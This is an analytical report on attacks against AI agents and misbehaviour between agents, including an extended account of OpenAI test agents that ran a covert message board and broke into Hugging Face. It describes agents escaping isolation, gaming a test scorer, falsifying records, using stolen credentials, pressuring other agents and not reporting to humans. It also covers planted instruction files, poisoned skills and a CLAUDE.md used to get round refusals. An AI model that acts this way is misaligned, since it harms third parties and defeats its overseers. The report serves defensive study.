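In *Mind Viruses*, some newer models resisted a teammate's prompt to adopt an ideology, but that is a much odder request than reviewing a pull request, and their resistance may not carry over to routine work. A better test would give a model the same request and the same tools, and change only the sender, from a user to another agent. It would also include harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything from other agents would pass the security test but be useless in a team.

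Until someone runs such a test on current models, the cases hint that a request that looks routine may be enough for an attacker, even if the model doesn't trust other agents in general. Lisichkin's triage agent complied only after the request looked like part of its job, and Zenity's agents similarly followed links in posts that read like normal forum chatter.

### What a verified sender proves

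Making agents prove who they are does not prevent a trusted agent from being deceived into sending a harmful request. Suppose a theatre has an enquiries agent that reads email from the public and a refunds agent that can pay out money. The refunds agent accepts requests only from the enquiries agent, which signs each one with a secret key. A stranger emails the false claim that the theatre has cancelled Saturday's performance and owes all 300 ticket holders refunds. The enquiries agent accepts the claim and sends the refunds agent a signed request for 300 refunds.

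The genuine signature proves that the enquiries agent sent the request and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the theatre cancelled the performance. A longer key or a stricter login would not help, because nobody impersonated anyone. To catch the error, the refunds agent would have to check the theatre's own schedule, which the public cannot edit. That check would work even if the refunds agent did not know who sent the request.

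The real cases went wrong in similar ways.

| Case | What the software checked | Why the request passed | What the check missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | The permissions of the person who started the task | An administrator had started it | The instruction came from a user with no right to read the other ticket |
| Google's repository | Whether a trusted account had posted the comment | adk-bot was a collaborator | The comment repeated an outsider's text |
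| MCP Toolbox | Some of the values supplied for the web request | Those values were acceptable | The redirection led to a forbidden address |

The Toolbox was the simplest to repair, because the company's rules already specify which addresses are forbidden and a program can look them up. A similar check would work for the refunds agent if the theatre keeps a reliable schedule. In Google's repository, the only record that the maintainers want a review of a given pull request is the comment in which one of them asks for it, and the triage agent could write that comment. Lisichkin recommends that no agent be able to start a more privileged one without a control that a prompt injection cannot forge. A maintainer's click on a button that agents cannot press would qualify, though it would take up some of the time the agents were supposed to save.

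Better standards for identifying agents do not remove this problem. MCP already supported OAuth, a common method of giving a program limited access to an account without the account's password. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, lists OAuth-based authorisation among the improvements in the protocol's revision of 28 July 2026, but argues that the revision leaves enforcement to individual services and their developers. OAuth lets a service identify which program is calling and what that program may do, but not whether a sentence in a stranger's ticket prompted the call. Google developers Saboo and Dong (2026) make a similar point in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, where they wrote that traditional perimeter security does not detect how an agent behaves internally.

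Identity still matters. In the Google case, if the triage agent had posted from its own account, with no collaborator status, the review agent would have ignored its comment however well the attacker had worded it. The check failed because the agent shared a status that Google's developers had meant for trusted people. ServiceNow's case is harder because the administrator really had started the task and was entitled to read the confidential ticket. Giving each agent a separate account would not have changed the outcome if those accounts still acted with the administrator's permissions. The software would have needed to track whose words the agent was following and consider the rights of the person who wrote the ticket.

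## Skills, instruction files and software packages as carriers of instructions

In Google's repository, an attacker had to write a new pull request for each attempt. An instruction in a skill or an instruction file can work for much longer, because the agent's software reloads it in later sessions and presents it to the model as guidance for the job.

### How each one reaches the model

Anthropic developed the skill format and published it as an open standard in late 2025, according to ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy*. A skill is a folder with a file called SKILL.md, which holds instructions that the agent reads when a task calls for them. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and templates.

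Tool descriptions come from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) explains that a user usually finds a server in a public registry and adds it to a host, such as the code editor Cursor. The host gives the model a description of each tool, written by the server's publisher. The model uses these descriptions to choose tools, and the host turns the model's output into calls to them. Tool poisoning means hiding instructions for the agent in a tool's description.

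Suppose a choir's agent has a tool that transposes sheet music, and the tool's description also contains an instruction to attach the choir's membership list to every email the agent sends. The code for transposing music may be flawless. The agent might follow the instruction even if it never uses the tool, because the description is in its context window whenever the tool's server is connected.

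Instruction files are kept in a project's folder, where OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, looks for AGENTS.md and Anthropic's Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md. Programmers use these files to explain things like how to run the project's tests. The file is usually part of the project's repository, so anyone who copies a stranger's repository may also be copying the stranger's instructions.

### Why scanners miss harmful prose

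A scanner can recognise known malware or a command that deletes a disk. An instruction to copy the settings file to the team's server is harder to judge, because the same words can describe routine work or theft, depending on whether the team actually owns the server.

The ReadSecBench benchmark tests whether AI agents follow malicious steps added to README files, which explain how to set up a piece of software. It contains 500 of these altered files and was run on agents based on Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) reports that direct commands succeeded about 84% of the time and suggestions succeeded less often. When the malicious step was in a document two links away from the README, the attack succeeded in about 91% of tests. A scanner that read only the README would miss a step placed there.

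Rule-based scanners often raised false alarms because legitimate documentation is full of commands and file paths. AI classifiers raised fewer false alarms but missed malicious steps, especially in linked files. Fifteen people each read three files and flagged anything unusual, but none identified an attack. The published percentages imply that they found nothing odd in 24 of the 45 reviews, complained about grammar or wording in 18, and suggested in three that something might be inappropriate without saying what. A security expert looking specifically for theft might have caught more.

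The cause of any damage can also be hard to find afterwards. Noma Security, a company that studies and sells protection for agents, argues that defenders can see what an agent sends to an MCP tool and what comes back, but can't see how a skill's text affects the model. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) explains that a log might show that an agent loaded a skill and later deleted a file, but linking the two would be guesswork. The distinction between tools and skills is useful but too sharp, because a poisoned tool description is also text in the context window, and its effect on the model is also hard to see. The log would record the choir's email and its attachment, but not which sentence prompted the agent to attach the list.

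### The Ox Security study of 542,207 components

Ox Security, which sells software-security products, analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. They came from npm and PyPI, the main public collections of JavaScript and Python packages, and from MCP servers and skills. Infosecurity Magazine gives these figures from Ox's report, *Plug and Pray*:

| What Ox found | Share of flagged MCP servers | Share of flagged skills |
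|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | 26% |
| Code that runs on installation or import | 16% | 0% |
| Instructions to send data out | Not given | 44% |

These are shares of the components that Ox had already flagged as suspicious. If Ox had flagged 500 skills out of 50,000, for example, 26% would be 130 skills, or 0.26% of the total. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't report how many components Ox flagged or how, so an owner can't use the figures to estimate how likely a randomly chosen skill is to be dangerous. The shares could also depend on the search method. A search for hostile text would find a lot of it, while one that began with known malware would miss many skills that contain only hostile text.

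The flagged skills could have contained harmful code despite the 0%. A skill is mostly a folder of files to copy, so it may have no installation program to hide code in, but its scripts can still do damage when the agent runs them later. The 44% is harder to interpret. If it has the same base as the 26%, at least 18% of the flagged skills told agents to send data out but weren't counted as prompt injection. Some of those may have been thefts that Ox put in another category, and others may have been legitimate, since a backup skill has to send data somewhere.

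For MCP servers, Ox's other findings suggest that two common checks would often fail. It reports that 67% ran on the publisher's own machines, where a customer can't inspect the code. It also found that 82% were malicious in the first version it observed, so a customer who watched for suspicious changes would have had no clean version for comparison. (The 82% presumably refers to servers that Ox considered malicious, because it can't plausibly describe all MCP servers.)

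OX Security benefits commercially if companies conclude that their existing tools are inadequate, and its chief executive used the study to call for a new model of software trust. This is a reason to examine the method and the list of flagged components before relying on the percentages. OX says that in an earlier test, nine of eleven MCP marketplaces accepted a malicious server without review, and only GitHub's managed registry blocked it. That result is easier to interpret because acceptance is simple to verify and needs no classifier, although it doesn't show that anyone would have installed the server.

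### Malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, was hosting malware by early February 2026. Nolan reports that a group called OpenSourceMalware found 14 fake skills, uploaded within days of each other and presented as cryptocurrency trading tools. One reached ClawHub's front page and tricked people into pasting a command that downloaded scripts for stealing data or cryptocurrency wallets.

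The security company Koi audited 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, of which 335 used fake prerequisites (The Hacker News, 2026). Their instructions claimed that the skill needed another program, which was in fact Atomic Stealer, malware that steals data from Apple computers. Such a skill need not contain any malware itself, because whoever follows its instructions gets the malware from elsewhere. That could be a person following a set-up guide or an agent doing the set-up for its owner, and Koi's count does not separate the two.

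Other companies got very different results.

| Who counted | Skills examined | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 2,857 | 341 malicious skills | 11.9% |
| Koi, by 16 February | More than 10,700 | 824 malicious skills | About 7.7% |
| Bitdefender, as reported by Unit 42 | Not given | Skills with malicious payloads | About 17% |
| Snyk, confirmed by people | 3,984 | 76 malicious payloads | 1.9%, if each was in a separate skill |
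| Snyk, all flaws | 3,984 | 1,467 skills with at least one security flaw | 36.8% |

Snyk's largest figure includes honest authors' mistakes, such as leaving an API key in the code, so it is a poor measure of how many skills were attacks. Its smallest figure is probably too low because it includes only what reviewers confirmed. Koi's two audits are the most comparable. The number of malicious skills more than doubled between them, but the marketplace grew almost fourfold, so the malicious share fell. Some of the new malicious skills pretended to scan other skills for security problems.

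Koi's report is narrated by "Alex", an OpenClaw agent that a Koi researcher had set up to help with the audit and that also got new skills from ClawHub. An agent that reads suspicious skills is exposed to the malicious instructions it is looking for, so it needs restricted access even more than an ordinary user's agent does.

OpenClaw responded by sending every published skill to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google. The check includes Code Insight, which uses a language model to analyse a skill's contents. ClawHub blocks downloads of skills that VirusTotal flags as malicious and puts warnings on suspicious ones, according to Cyber Security News' *OpenClaw Partners with VirusTotal to Secure AI Agent Skill Marketplace*. A language model should be better than a list of known malware at detecting a fake prerequisite. But AI classifiers also missed instructions in the README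 tests, and the scan is "not a silver bullet", according to a warning reported in TechInformed's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning for ClawHub skills*.

A skill can also become malicious after it passes a scan. Noma argues that skills are fairly safe from "rug pulls", in which a publisher makes a trusted tool malicious, because a skill is usually a static file that the user has to update by hand, whereas some MCP servers fetch their newest version every time an agent loads them. Manual updating protects people who keep a clean copy they already have, but not new users or anyone who updates. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported on attackers who cloned existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. Zenity Labs, which found them, traced 1.7 million downloads to one family of skills. Downloads overstate the number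 of victims, since one person can download a skill several times and some may have downloaded it before the attackers added the code.

### A library that writes its own AGENTS.md

An attacker can add an instruction file to a project through a software package that creates one. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test of this on Codex by the company's AI Red Team.

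Researchers wrote a malicious library and a small greeting program that depended on it. They turned off Codex's internet access and then, acting as the developer, asked Codex to change the greeting. When Codex built the program, the library ran and checked whether it was inside Codex. On an ordinary developer's machine, it would have done nothing unusual. Inside Codex, it created an AGENTS.md file with instructions for Codex to add a five-minute delay to the program, ignore the developer's request and hide what had happened.

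Codex followed the planted file. It also added a comment to the code asking any AI that summarised the change not to mention the delay. Codex wrote this comment for another agent to read, whereas people had written the library and its instructions. A developer who relied on an AI summary might therefore have been misled by two agents, only the first of which had seen the file.

OpenAI acknowledged NVIDIA's report but concluded that the attack did not add much to the risk of a compromised dependency, according to an AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's page. That is mostly right for this test, since the library was already running code in Codex's workspace and could have added the delay itself. Taking over Codex still helped the attacker, because an agent can find a suitable place in unfamiliar code and write a plausible description of the change. The demonstration was clumsy, as any developer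 who ran the program would have noticed the old greeting. A subtler file could have let Codex make the requested change as well.

OpenAI's argument doesn't cover attackers who have no code running on the victim's machine. Waizman (2026), in *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md*, reports that the command-line version of Codex, in its non-interactive mode, silently carried out hostile instructions from a project's AGENTS.md before it began the user's task. An attacker could add such instructions to the AGENTS.md of a public repository and wait for someone to run Codex there. Waizman compares AGENTS.md to a Makefile, a file of commands for building a program. Running an agent in an unknown repository is about as risky as running its Makefile, but programmers know that a Makefile runs commands and may still think of AGENTS.md as documentation.

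The security company Check Point found similar problems in other project files. A hidden entry in Claude Code's settings file could run an attacker's command as soon as the agent opened a project, and another file could start a malicious MCP server without a warning. ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla*, a Finnish news report, says the flaws have been fixed. These flaws were easier to deal with than a hostile AGENTS.md because a setting that starts a program has a definite effect, and the software can ask for permission before applying it.

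Check Point also describes a case in which the agent's own user wrote the instruction file. An attacker used Claude Code to break into the systems of nine Mexican government agencies. Claude refused at first, so the attacker put instructions for penetration testing (authorised attacks that check a system's defences) in CLAUDE.md. Every later session loaded them, and the agent ran 5,317 commands over 34 sessions. The file clearly saved the attacker from having to overcome refusals in each session. It is less clear that the file's privileged position made the agent comply, because the same cover story might have worked in an ordinary message.

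### An AGENTS.md file in a Downloads folder

In October 2026, the company Forever Security reported a hostile instruction file on a customer's computer. Its software had blocked a coding agent from installing function-color, a known malicious npm package. The researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, traced the install instruction to an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, where the agent was working. Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) dates the report to 22 October.

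Nobody knew how the file had got into the Downloads folder, but the researchers suspect a website, because common browsers let a page save a file there without a click. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that the news site BleepingComputer confirmed this with a harmless demonstration. Operating systems ask for approval before they run a downloaded program, but they don't treat a text file as a program.

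The researchers tested the file on Codex, mostly replacing the malware with a harmless program that opened a calculator. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that Codex ran the substitute or the malware in more than 90% of attempts. Whatever task the user gave it, Codex first changed its own settings and then installed the package. The new settings applied to the whole computer, so later sessions in other folders also ran the attacker's command. The file was 13 kilobytes long and looked like dull engineering guidelines. Codex refused a short request to install the package, so the dull style seems to have been part of the attack.

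Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in trusted folders, and Downloads becomes trusted after the user has worked there. The 90% therefore applies to people who have already used Codex in that folder. Forever says about half its customers run a coding agent in Downloads at least sometimes, and it recorded more than 1,300 starts of Claude Code there. However, its customers are organisations that pay to have their agents monitored, and a customer may be counted even if only one employee runs an agent in Downloads.

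Claude Code was harder to fool. The researchers wrote a CLAUDE.md with instructions to send the agent's traffic through a server they controlled, which the file presented as a company gateway. Claude Code did so about half the time. The traffic included the user's login token, which the researchers used to take over the account. In about a fifth of tests, they could also run commands within the same session. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* says that the file on the customer's machine also contained instructions to steal tokens, but Help Net Security's more detailed account attributes the token theft only to the researchers' CLAUDE.md.

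Weizman and Samet argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. They are right about the current design, but the companies could change it. Codex already distinguishes between trusted and untrusted folders, so it could always treat Downloads as untrusted, or ask before following a new instruction file. For now, the researchers advise people to keep agents out of Downloads, read any instruction file they didn't write, leave sandboxes and approval prompts on, and replace the login token if they find a planted file.

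Unlike the NVIDIA library case, this attack may have required only a visit to a web page. The visitor could have been an agent, since about a quarter of the sessions Forever monitored opened a browser. The file was written for Codex, so its intended reader was an agent, but its author could have been a person or a model.

### Packages that agents choose, leak and write

Agents sometimes install dangerous packages even when no one has planted an instruction to do so. Language models can invent package names while writing code, and an attacker who notices an invented name can register it and publish malware under it. *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* (2026) calls this slopsquatting. The attacker doesn't have to persuade the agent to install the package, because the agent was already going to install one by that name.

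The same thing can happen with documentation. Some websites have a file called llms.txt to help AI agents read the site. Researchers examined 8,265 such files and a longer variant on 6,214 domains, and found 120 that mentioned packages or web domains nobody had registered. They registered some of the names and uploaded packages that sent them a report when installed. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* says that the first report from a Fortune 500 company arrived in less than an hour, followed by a few dozen more. In this case, agents did install the packages, including Claude, Codex and Hermes. Some of the names may also have come from language models, although old links and typing errors would have had the same effect.

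Packages can leak secrets as well as carry instructions. Check Point examined about 46,500 published packages and found 428 that accidentally included Claude Code's local settings file. Roughly 33 of those files, or about one in 13, contained credentials that still worked. Anyone who downloaded one of those 33 or so packages could have used the credentials without attacking an agent.

Agents can also treat contributions to a project as instructions. In a test described in Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026), Elad Meged of Novee Security put a bug report in the description of a pull request. A bot took commands from the report, got approval to run them and posted the output where Meged could read it. The test worked in three vendors' own repositories with their default settings. In another case, listed by Noma, Amazon's Q coding assistant received instructions through a malicious pull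 request to wipe its user's files and cloud resources. People, rather than other agents, set up both attacks.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, wrote a malicious PyPI package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). That figure does not show who installed the package. A person, an automatic build or another agent could have installed it, because PyPI gives the same package to all of them.

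## OpenAI's agents and the package repository they used as a message board

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone, with no internet access and no way to contact each other. But they left each other messages in Artifactory, an internal repository from which they fetched software packages. Agents read and acted on what other agents had written, with no outsider planting instructions there.

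OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package repository, so that agents would not have to download packages from public collections. Many of the agents logged in with the same credential, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The credential also let them store files that the others could read, so agents with no direct way to communicate could leave each other messages in the repository.

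### A request for a missing file

The first known message dates from 12 May, during a training run. An agent needed a file of protein data that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have a copy, and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found notes like this and began to leave their own. The shared credential already let them read and write files, so they did not have to exploit a vulnerability.

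The notes soon helped agents do things that OpenAI had tried to prevent. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the board. In June agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory, and they used the board to share commands, results and credentials.

OpenAI traces the habit to training, which teaches some models to divide a task among several agents that communicate through an official tool. OpenAI believes the models generalised from this and looked for other channels when they didn't have the tool, and that training then reinforced the behaviour. Serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have, became much more common in one of the training runs behind the model that later drove the break-in.

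The evidence for May and most of June comes from OpenAI and the advisers it hired. The independent inquiry covered only events from 26 June onwards.

### Repairs that left the channel open

People at OpenAI noticed the board at least twice before the July break-in. In late May, one team saw an agent using it. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led responders to an evaluation in which agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

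Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use made Artifactory unavailable. Responders found signs that someone had gained administrator control of it, and took it offline. Over 5 and 6 July, OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the functions agents had abused and limited the requests they could send. The rebuild also erased the message board, a side effect according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The leaders of the July response did not know the board existed or why communication between the agents mattered. They therefore blocked the ways agents had gained extra rights, but agents could still put text where other agents would find it.

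OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and by the next day agents had a new message board, this time using folder names as messages. They could create folders without logging in, so removing the shared credential did not stop them. Some agents also communicated through traces that their requests left in the repository, so blocking folder creation might not have stopped them either.

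Most of the agents on the new board ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had trained this model while the first board existed, and erasing the old messages had not changed it. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among those 198. The agent that founded the board had concluded that its task was impossible. At about 16:00 UTC on 8 July, it found that it could create folders, and seven hours later it posted a request for help. Within a few hours of that post, more than 50 agents were writing to the board.

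### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days on site over three visits. After the second visit, OpenAI estimated that the transcripts it had given them covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied more, bringing the total to about 1,300. The researchers matched 99 of 100 randomly sampled messages to agents in the larger set, so their record of which agents used the board is probably close to complete.

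OpenAI limited the inquiry by Wijk and colleagues to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later. The agreed questions did not include how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had handled the incident. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

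The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the researchers gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved in the break-in. The model made mistakes that the researchers took some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The researchers could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. The message counts are therefore more reliable than the explanations of why agents acted as they did. The figure of 700 participants also depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of the transcripts.

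### Who joined the attack

About 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part, though some may have done so only briefly.

The 90% figure describes an unusual group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never used the board. Those that did had usually got stuck on an impossible task and then spent hours reading other agents' ideas for cheating. The inquiry had no comparison group of similar agents without a board, so it can't show how many would have attacked Hugging Face on their own.

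Some agents probably would have tried this even without the message board. On 13 May, an agent looking for the missing protein file used a Hugging Face credential that somebody had exposed on the internet, and OpenAI does not report that another agent suggested it. The board made a bigger difference to what happened next, because hundreds of agents could use whatever one of them found.

### From a post to a break-in

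The attack grew out of a series of posts, each of which gave other agents something to act on.

| Time in July (UTC) | What an agent posted | What other agents did |
|---|---|---|
| 9th, morning | A request for Hugging Face credentials, to open a restricted dataset | Some began searching for credentials |
| 10th, about 09:40 | Working credentials that it had found in a public dataset | Tried to get into private datasets |
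| 11th, about 05:00 | A way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose data, and credentials obtained with it | Reproduced the method, and hundreds switched to the attack |
| 11th, from the afternoon | Assignments for separate parts of the attack | Took on the work and posted their results |

According to OpenAI, the second post contained 14 credentials that belonged to Hugging Face users and gave permission to change data. The agent that wrote the post had already tested them, so other agents could use them immediately. On 11 July, Hugging Face's own credentials appeared on the board 26 minutes after the first disclosure from a Hugging Face server. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. By 13 July, agents had run commands on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

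An agent could benefit from the break-in without breaking into anything itself. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent took a credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset, which only required reading a message and sending an ordinary request.

Agents also delegated work. The founding agent gave its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger compute budget. The newcomer became the board's main coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work from this coordinator, directly or through other agents.

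The coordinator had recruiters look for agents with little budget left and persuade them to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. One agent agreed, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it to keep its promise, saying that the first agent's own result was already worthless and the information would "save hundreds". The first agent seems to have given in, though the researchers did not confirm that it ran the experiment.

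A false belief also spread through the board and helped to cause a break-in at Hugging Face. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But some had read the ExploitGym paper, and they told the others that the scorer would check how an agent had obtained its flag. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, including by falsifying parts of their own records, and attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the scorer worked.

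### Names, signatures and vetoes

Agents chose their own names on the board, and any agent could post under another's name. Wijk and colleagues matched messages to transcripts and found that most agents used their names consistently. On the morning of 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another and set off an action that nobody wanted.

The agents responded by signing messages. An agent posted a public key and attached to each message a signature that only the holder of the matching private key could make. By the end of the day, 19 agents had posted keys and sent 429 signed messages, less than 1% of the board's traffic since 8 July. At least one agent ran a script because it was signed, without checking the signature. By then the main attack was over, so almost all the requests that shaped it had come from unverified senders.

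Signatures could show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not which agent held it, since no trusted party had linked the keys to agents. They also could not show whether a message was true, as with the theatre's signed request for refunds.

The agents had more success with informal rules about who could change what. They marked who owned shared work, asked each other to hold off, and vetoed plans. In one team, the agent in charge of a stored file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write there. It announced a countdown to restoring the file and went ahead when no one vetoed the plan. The owner later thanked it.

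Other agents followed the rules only in form. One proposed a risky action and allowed about 40 seconds for objections. Another complained on the board that a different agent was blocking its work and had ignored its requests to pause. Artifactory did not enforce any of these rules, so they worked only if the agents chose to obey them.

### Agents that objected

Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One continued the attack after writing in its reasoning: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials.

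An objection on the board could stop another agent's plan. One agent found that it could send email from a system the agents had compromised, and asked whether it should write to a dataset's owner for access. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it. The objecting agent used the same name as the one that had posted the Hugging Face credentials. It apparently objected specifically to deceiving a person, since it was willing to break into a company's servers.

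Agents could also pressure each other to act despite their doubts. OpenAI describes one agent that paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, because its instructions covered only the test program. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI gives this as an example of how agents can be manipulated when they don't consistently distrust each other's goals.

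No agent is known to have alerted a person. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered it. Some of these agents decided that reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it. At least one agent posted a security concern on the message board instead. A reporting channel might have helped in the few cases where an agent wanted one, but it would not have changed much if the rest never thought of using it.

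### The readers had their own reasons to act

Prompt injection usually makes an agent serve someone whose aims conflict with its owner's, often without the agent knowing it. On the message board, the agents reading the posts already had the same goal as the agents writing them, which was to pass the test, so the readers were not tricked into cheating.

The reasons agents gave for joining the attack support this. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol examine 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and record one or more motives for each. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, while only 25 had received an assignment. The researchers did not check this analysis carefully, but the gap is large. Explicit coordination, such as assignments and requests to hold off, made up only about 5% of the messages the researchers could classify. Most of the rest shared information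 or asked questions. A filter that removed every order from the board would have left the credentials and methods, which were enough for an agent that already wanted to use them.

It also helped that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. They often understood each other's extremely terse messages at once, possibly because they had similar tasks and training. They were writing to near copies of themselves, so they had less need than an outsider to work out what would persuade another agent.

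However, the incident differs from prompt injection only in degree. OpenAI lists four patterns that contributed to it: cheating, persisting at seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without authorisation and adopting other agents' goals. Some agents stopped pursuing their own tasks and worked for what they called the swarm. The agents that gave up their own chances after a recruiter pressured them are especially similar to victims of injection, because messages changed what they were trying to achieve. One OpenAI researcher suggested that training in teamwork may have led agents to treat each other's requests as instructions. Labelling messages as coming from other agents would not have helped, because the readers already knew this and many took it as a reason to cooperate.

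### OpenAI's conclusions and the access changes

OpenAI attributes the incident to weaknesses in both security and alignment, which here means whether the models kept to what OpenAI had asked of them. On security, it concludes that organisations need several independent controls, so that a flaw in one service does not give access to everything else. On alignment, it calls the incident an outlier that resulted from a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that diverted other agents from their goals. However, several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, so the board itself was not an outlier.

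OpenAI considers communication useful when agents work on the same task through a tool it provides, and objects to agents with separate tasks building their own channel. The distinction is reasonable because a company can log and monitor its own tool. But one agent can also pass a bad goal to another through an official tool. OpenAI plans to train and test models to resist manipulation over unverified channels, and messages on verified channels may need similar scrutiny.

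The changes to access began before the break-in and became much stricter after OpenAI connected its agents to it on 20 July.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|
| 5–6 July | Rebuilt Artifactory, removed the shared credential from new workloads and restricted the requests agents could make |
| From 20 July | Disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created |
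| From 20 July | Blocked the ExploitGym test, cut off the research agents' outbound network access at first, and later removed Artifactory from their environment |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and use of the internal model and of models derived from it |
| Under way in August | Limiting network access to approved destinations, running risky code in separate virtual machines, and isolating, restricting or replacing shared services |

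In its first statement, in July, OpenAI acknowledged that the stricter controls would slow its research.

Removing Artifactory was a more thorough remedy than the July rebuild, partly because agents had left material there that other agents could use. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found code and secret key material from the earlier activity in parts of Artifactory that anyone on the network could read. They used these to regain administrator access. The agents that had left the material did not need to contact them or even still be running.

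Agents will still need software packages, and whatever replaces Artifactory could become another message board. OpenAI says in its report that shared services must not offer a way around the isolation, but does not explain how a replacement would prevent one agent from leaving text for another. Giving each agent its own credential would make messages easier to trace, but only if the service refused requests without one, because agents could use the July board without logging in.

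OpenAI is also expanding its automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI improved the system's detection of this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June the on-call staff let the evaluation continue after finding the message board.

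## Recording where text came from and limiting what it can trigger

The agents on OpenAI's message board could check that two signed messages came from the holder of the same key, but this did not settle whether to act on them. An agent that receives text from another agent needs to establish who sent it, whether anyone has altered it, and whether it should be allowed to influence what the agent does next. Signatures and hashes work well for the first two. For the third, researchers record where the text came from and have ordinary software, instead of the model, decide what it can trigger.

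### What a signature covers

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular private key signed the message and that nobody has changed it since. A hash involves no key, so it can reveal a change but not identify a sender. For example, an owner who recorded the hash of a Moltbook post when approving it could have detected a later edit.

An operator can also sign a description of its agent that lists the agent's name, network address and abilities. The signature helps other agents avoid impostors, but it doesn't prove that the agent is safe or does what the operator claims. Other agents read the description, so it can carry an injected instruction just as a tool description can.

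A signature covers the message but not what the sender read before writing it. If an agent copies an injected instruction into its message, the instruction therefore gets a valid signature, as the false claim behind the theatre's refunds did.

### How labels combine

Information-flow control, a method from the 1970s, uses labels to track data through a computer system. Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft applied it to AI agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). Each piece of data that enters the system gets an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, based on its source. For example, a company's own database might be trusted and a public web page untrusted.

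Anything derived from several inputs takes the least trusted label among them. If z is derived from x and y, then

label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

where ⊔, called the join, gives the more restrictive of the two labels. Trusted joined with untrusted is untrusted.

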